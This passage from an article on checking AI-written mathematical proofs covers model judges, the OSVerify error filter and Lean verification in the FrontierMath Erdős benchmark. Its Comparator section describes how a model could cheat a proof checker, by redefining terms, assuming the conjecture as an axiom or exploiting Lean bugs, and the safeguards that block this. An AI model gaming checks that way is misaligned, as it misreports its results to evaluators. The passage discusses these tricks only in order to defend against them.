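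2. A model receives the original problem, one candidate solution and one of the related questions, and tries to answer that question.
3. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one.
4. After many attempts, the candidate's score is the share of answers that were right.

With n related questions and T attempts at each, the score of a candidate solution C is

U(C) = (1/nT) × Σᵢ Σₜ vᵢₜ,

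where vᵢₜ is 1 if attempt t at question i gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't.

In the Coxeter group problem, the correct solutions count the left cells of D₈, while a wrong one confuses left cells with irreducible representations. One of the related questions asks for the same quantity for E₇, which has 6,364 left cells but only 60 irreducible representations. A model that follows the wrong solution is likely to answer 60, or some other wrong number. The other related question concerns a different function on E₇ and B₇, so the confusion would do little harm there, and a wrong solution could still earn a fair score overall.

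With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, the method raised the AUC from 71.4% to 79.6%. The expert's solution scored higher than the average wrong one for 83% of the problems, up from 49%. Both methods used 64 runs and similar amounts of text, so the improvement did not come from extra computing. With the larger model Qwen3-235B, the AUC rose only from 69.5% to 71.4%.

In the same table, AceMath-72B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, had an AUC of 20.75%. Son and colleagues point out that it had a much smaller computing budget, but that alone should push the AUC towards 50%, not far below it. Reversing its ranking would give 79.25%, almost as good as the new method. The model was apparently responding to some feature that differed between correct and wrong solutions, such as their length or the style of the system that wrote them. Other scoring methods may have responded to the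 same feature, so an AUC on this set may not measure mathematical judgement alone.

The related questions also have to be moderately difficult. If the solver answers 98% of them correctly without help, even a perfect solution can add only two points. If the questions are too hard, the solver fails whichever solution it has read. Son and colleagues saw the effect of easy questions when they tested the method on Daft-Math, a set of 77 contest-level problems with close variants. With GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, the ordinary judge's top-scoring solution was correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the new method. The judge also had the higher AUC, 69% to 64%.

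The new method again outperformed the judge on harder questions adapted from research papers, with AUCs of 62% and 70% on two sets where the judge's AUC was close to 50%. This evidence is weaker because the correctness labels for the solutions also came from a model judge.

A false argument can score well if it also gives the right answers to the related questions. For example, if the related questions for the Auslander–Reiten item were only about other powers of τ, the false claim about separate copies of A would score as well as the correct proof.

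A benchmark builder who already has an answer key mainly needs these methods to find bad derivations behind right answers. Son and colleagues do not report results for such cases separately. Their AUCs cover all wrong solutions, including those that comparing the answer with the key would have caught.

### Grading olympiad proofs

Luong and colleagues tested model judges on their IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad-level proofs that human experts had marked from 0 to 7. The judge sees only the problem and the proof, and must classify the proof as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. These categories are about equally common, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

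In 2025, o3 chose the right category 54% of the time, the gold-medal version of Gemini Deep Think 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44%. Deep Think's skill at writing proofs did not make it the best at choosing the right category, but its marks had the lowest average error of the five models tested, at 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7.

Luong and colleagues also built a grader that receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the five judges by both measures, yet its average marks for 14 models correlated with those of the human experts at 0.96 on the basic proof problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

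This doesn't show how much the reference solution helped, because it is much easier to produce average marks that correlate than to mark each proof correctly. If a grader's marks have independent random errors of about 2 points, the average over 30 proofs will be off by about 2/√30, or 0.4 points. A builder could use such a grader to rank models even if many of its individual marks were wrong.

Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed errors in the overall logic and was too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions. This harshness could disadvantage a model that often solves problems in unconventional ways. They recommend using the grader alongside human experts, not in place of them.

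### Filtering solutions before an expert reads them

A model judge can also reduce the experts' work by discarding solutions that are clearly wrong. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a filter for this purpose called OSVerify. They limited how many valid solutions the filter could discard, then measured how many invalid ones it caught.

OSVerify separates finding errors from checking them. A model first splits the solution into two parts, then splits each part again unless it is short enough. The model lists possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, and is given the full text each time. A second step checks each suggested error 16 times, each time classifying it as not a real error, minor or substantial. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts for any one error, and the filter rejects solutions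 whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

Checking one specific objection seems to be easier than judging a whole proof. On solutions to First Proof's problems, GPT-OSS-120B had an AUC of 68% when it judged complete solutions and 90% when it judged suggested errors. (GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, decided which of the suggested errors were really substantial.)

The First Proof test used 94 solutions that humans had judged, 35 valid and 59 invalid. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with *voting*, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times and the filter rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. Both methods used GPT-OSS-120B and could reject at most 5% of the valid solutions, or one of the 35.

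| Method | Invalid solutions caught | Solutions left for experts, out of 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 36% | About 72 |
| OSVerify | 58% | About 59 |
| OSVerify, with extra training on labelled errors | 62% | About 56 |

Even with the best version, experts would have to read about 60% of the solutions. About 25 of the 59 solutions that the untrained version passes are invalid, so a builder could not treat a pass as proof that a derivation is sound.

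How much work the filter saves depends on how common valid solutions are. Let p be the share of solutions that are valid, s the share of invalid ones that the filter catches, and f the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. The number of solutions an expert has to read for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) / (p(1 − f)).

| Share of solutions that are valid | No filter | Voting | OSVerify |
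|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 68 | 45 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 37%, as in the First Proof set | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.05 |

The table uses the First Proof error rates throughout, with f at 5%. The saving is large when someone is searching through many bad attempts at an open problem, but small when a strong model is tested on a benchmark, where rejections are also harder to trust. If 90 of 100 solutions are valid, the filter catches about six of the ten invalid ones and may also reject four or five valid ones. An expert would have to check every rejection before the benchmark builder could mark a solution as failed.

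The error rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions they used to measure the results. There were also only 35 valid solutions, so rejecting one is consistent with a true rejection rate of up to about 15% for valid solutions. They ran a fairer test on problems from the Putnam, a university competition, setting the threshold on 100 other valid solutions. With a target of rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. No voting threshold met the target with enough confidence, so voting rejected nothing.

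Nie and colleagues used weak models for these tests to imitate problems beyond a judge's ability. They also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI papers presenting solutions to major mathematical problems. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, but the main results survived after corrections. A derivation check that failed any solution with a real error would have rejected all 11 papers, so separating minor errors from substantial ones is as important as finding them.

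Human labels can also be wrong. In another set, Hard2Verify, experts had marked every step of 42 solutions as correct, but Nie and colleagues found that five of the solutions were invalid. One concerned a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. It relied on the false assumption that every interior line runs all the way across the large rectangle, dividing it into parallel strips. A wide rectangle above two squares is a counterexample, since the line between the squares stops at the wide rectangle. Anyone who measures a judge against human labels should therefore have someone recheck the cases where the judge and the labels disagree.

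### What Lean checks

Lean avoids most of these errors of judgement. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules and rejects any proof with a missing step. But the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that this statement is the one a mathematician intended.

The Auslander–Reiten item is a simple example. Someone could enter its recurrence in Lean and prove that the eighth value is 37:

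```
def d : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 1
  | k + 1 => 9 * (k + 1) - d k

theorem eighth_value : d 8 = 37 := by rfl
```

The last line is a complete proof, because Lean can confirm the result by calculation. But the theorem is only about a sequence of whole numbers. The hard part of the problem is showing that the dimensions of the syzygies follow this recurrence, which the theorem does not cover. To check the whole derivation, someone would have to define the algebra, the module and τ in Lean and state the theorem in those terms.

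FrontierMath Erdős requires Lean proofs for its 68 open conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how a program called Comparator checks each submission. It starts from the benchmark's own copy of the formal statement and accepts a proof only if:

- the submission proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions behind every term
- it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms
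- the kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator runs it again from scratch.

These rules stop a model from cheating in some obvious ways, such as redefining "prime" to make a conjecture trivial or declaring the conjecture as an axiom. Comparator also runs the submission in isolation so that its code can't change the verdict. The builder still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation system.

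A model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so false conjectures are solvable too. This avoids a weakness of Epoch AI's earlier open-problem set, whose verifiers can often confirm only one outcome. Questions with more than two possible answers have to be adapted. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each number.

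In the first evaluation on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. According to the benchmark's web page, 17 of the conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

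### Checking that the statement is right

Fifty of the 68 formal statements come from a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). Epoch AI used a model to write the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website and selected the conjectures, reviewed each one. When the benchmark came out in September 2026, Epoch AI warned that errors might remain and said it was looking for more expert reviewers.

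Such errors are common. The Formal Conjectures collection has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures, and contributors have corrected 291 errors. In about half of these errors, the writer had misrepresented the original statement, for example by omitting a condition. Another third came from overlooking how Lean treats some object or operation, such as subtraction in the natural numbers, where 2 − 3 equals 0.

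One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but the formal version required the i-th coefficient to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim that began "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" was provable. Restricting i to numbers up to the degree fixed the error.

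Other errors make a statement false instead of trivially true. One conjecture states that, for any two large sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, some number from the first set plus some number from the second must be composite. The mathematician who posed it had large N in mind, but the formal version included N = 1. In that case both sets contain only 1, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. A model could have disproved the formal statement in a line or two without resolving the conjecture for large N.

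*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from its collection that are not open problems. At least 14 did not match the intended mathematics. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the weaker statements could lead to a false accept. At the same rate, a set of 68 would contain about two weakened statements, and GPT-6 Astra resolved two statements in its first evaluation. The comparison is rough because the audited statements included textbook exercises and simple tests of definitions.

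For this reason, the maintainers inspect any proof of an open conjecture by hand to see whether it settles the intended question. They also encourage contributors to add small test theorems for each new definition. A test that some polynomial has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. Automated provers also regularly attempt the statements, and most of the proofs and disproofs they find reveal a mistake in a statement.

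Someone has to review each statement carefully, but once it is right, Comparator can check any number of submissions against it, whereas First Proof needs new referee reports for every system. Having the statements before the proofs also helps. After an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July 2026, a formal proof confirmed it against the statement already in the collection, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the counterexample.

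A formal proof may also leave out some of what mathematicians want to know. One of GPT-6 Astra's results concerns infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, meaning that any subgraph with n vertices can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) edges. The Lean theorem shows only that there is some slowly growing function f for which every such graph needs at most three colours. Adamczewski and Bloom had to read the proof to find that the argument seems to give an explicit function, roughly log n/log log n.

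### Why Epoch AI first avoided Lean

Epoch AI did not use Lean for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in full in July 2026. It said it wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean and to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs. It also considered Lean a young programming platform that might have obscure bugs for AI systems to exploit. However, it expected formal methods to become more important as models got better at using them.

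FrontierMath Erdős followed less than two months later. Comparator partly addresses the worry about exploits, since its designers assumed that submitters would try to cheat. Epoch AI still thinks that Lean must have bugs, but expects false accepts to be rare and fairly easy to recognise. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems from the earlier set because their custom verifiers were not reliable enough at recognising correct solutions.

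The other two reasons still apply. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean, which counts as a failure. Writing the Lean version can be extremely expensive when a proof depends on a theorem that is missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. OpenAI's proof about the Erdős unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later Lean version had 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability for this reason.

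Coverage is also uneven. Of the 7,559 statements in Formal Conjectures, 4,689 concern number theory and only 180 algebraic geometry, though a statement can belong to more than one field. Erdős problems suit Lean because many need only whole numbers, graphs or points in the plane. ExpertMath's PGL₂ problem would be much harder to state in Lean. Its builder would probably first have to write Lean definitions for much of Deligne–Lusztig theory, then find a specialist to check them.
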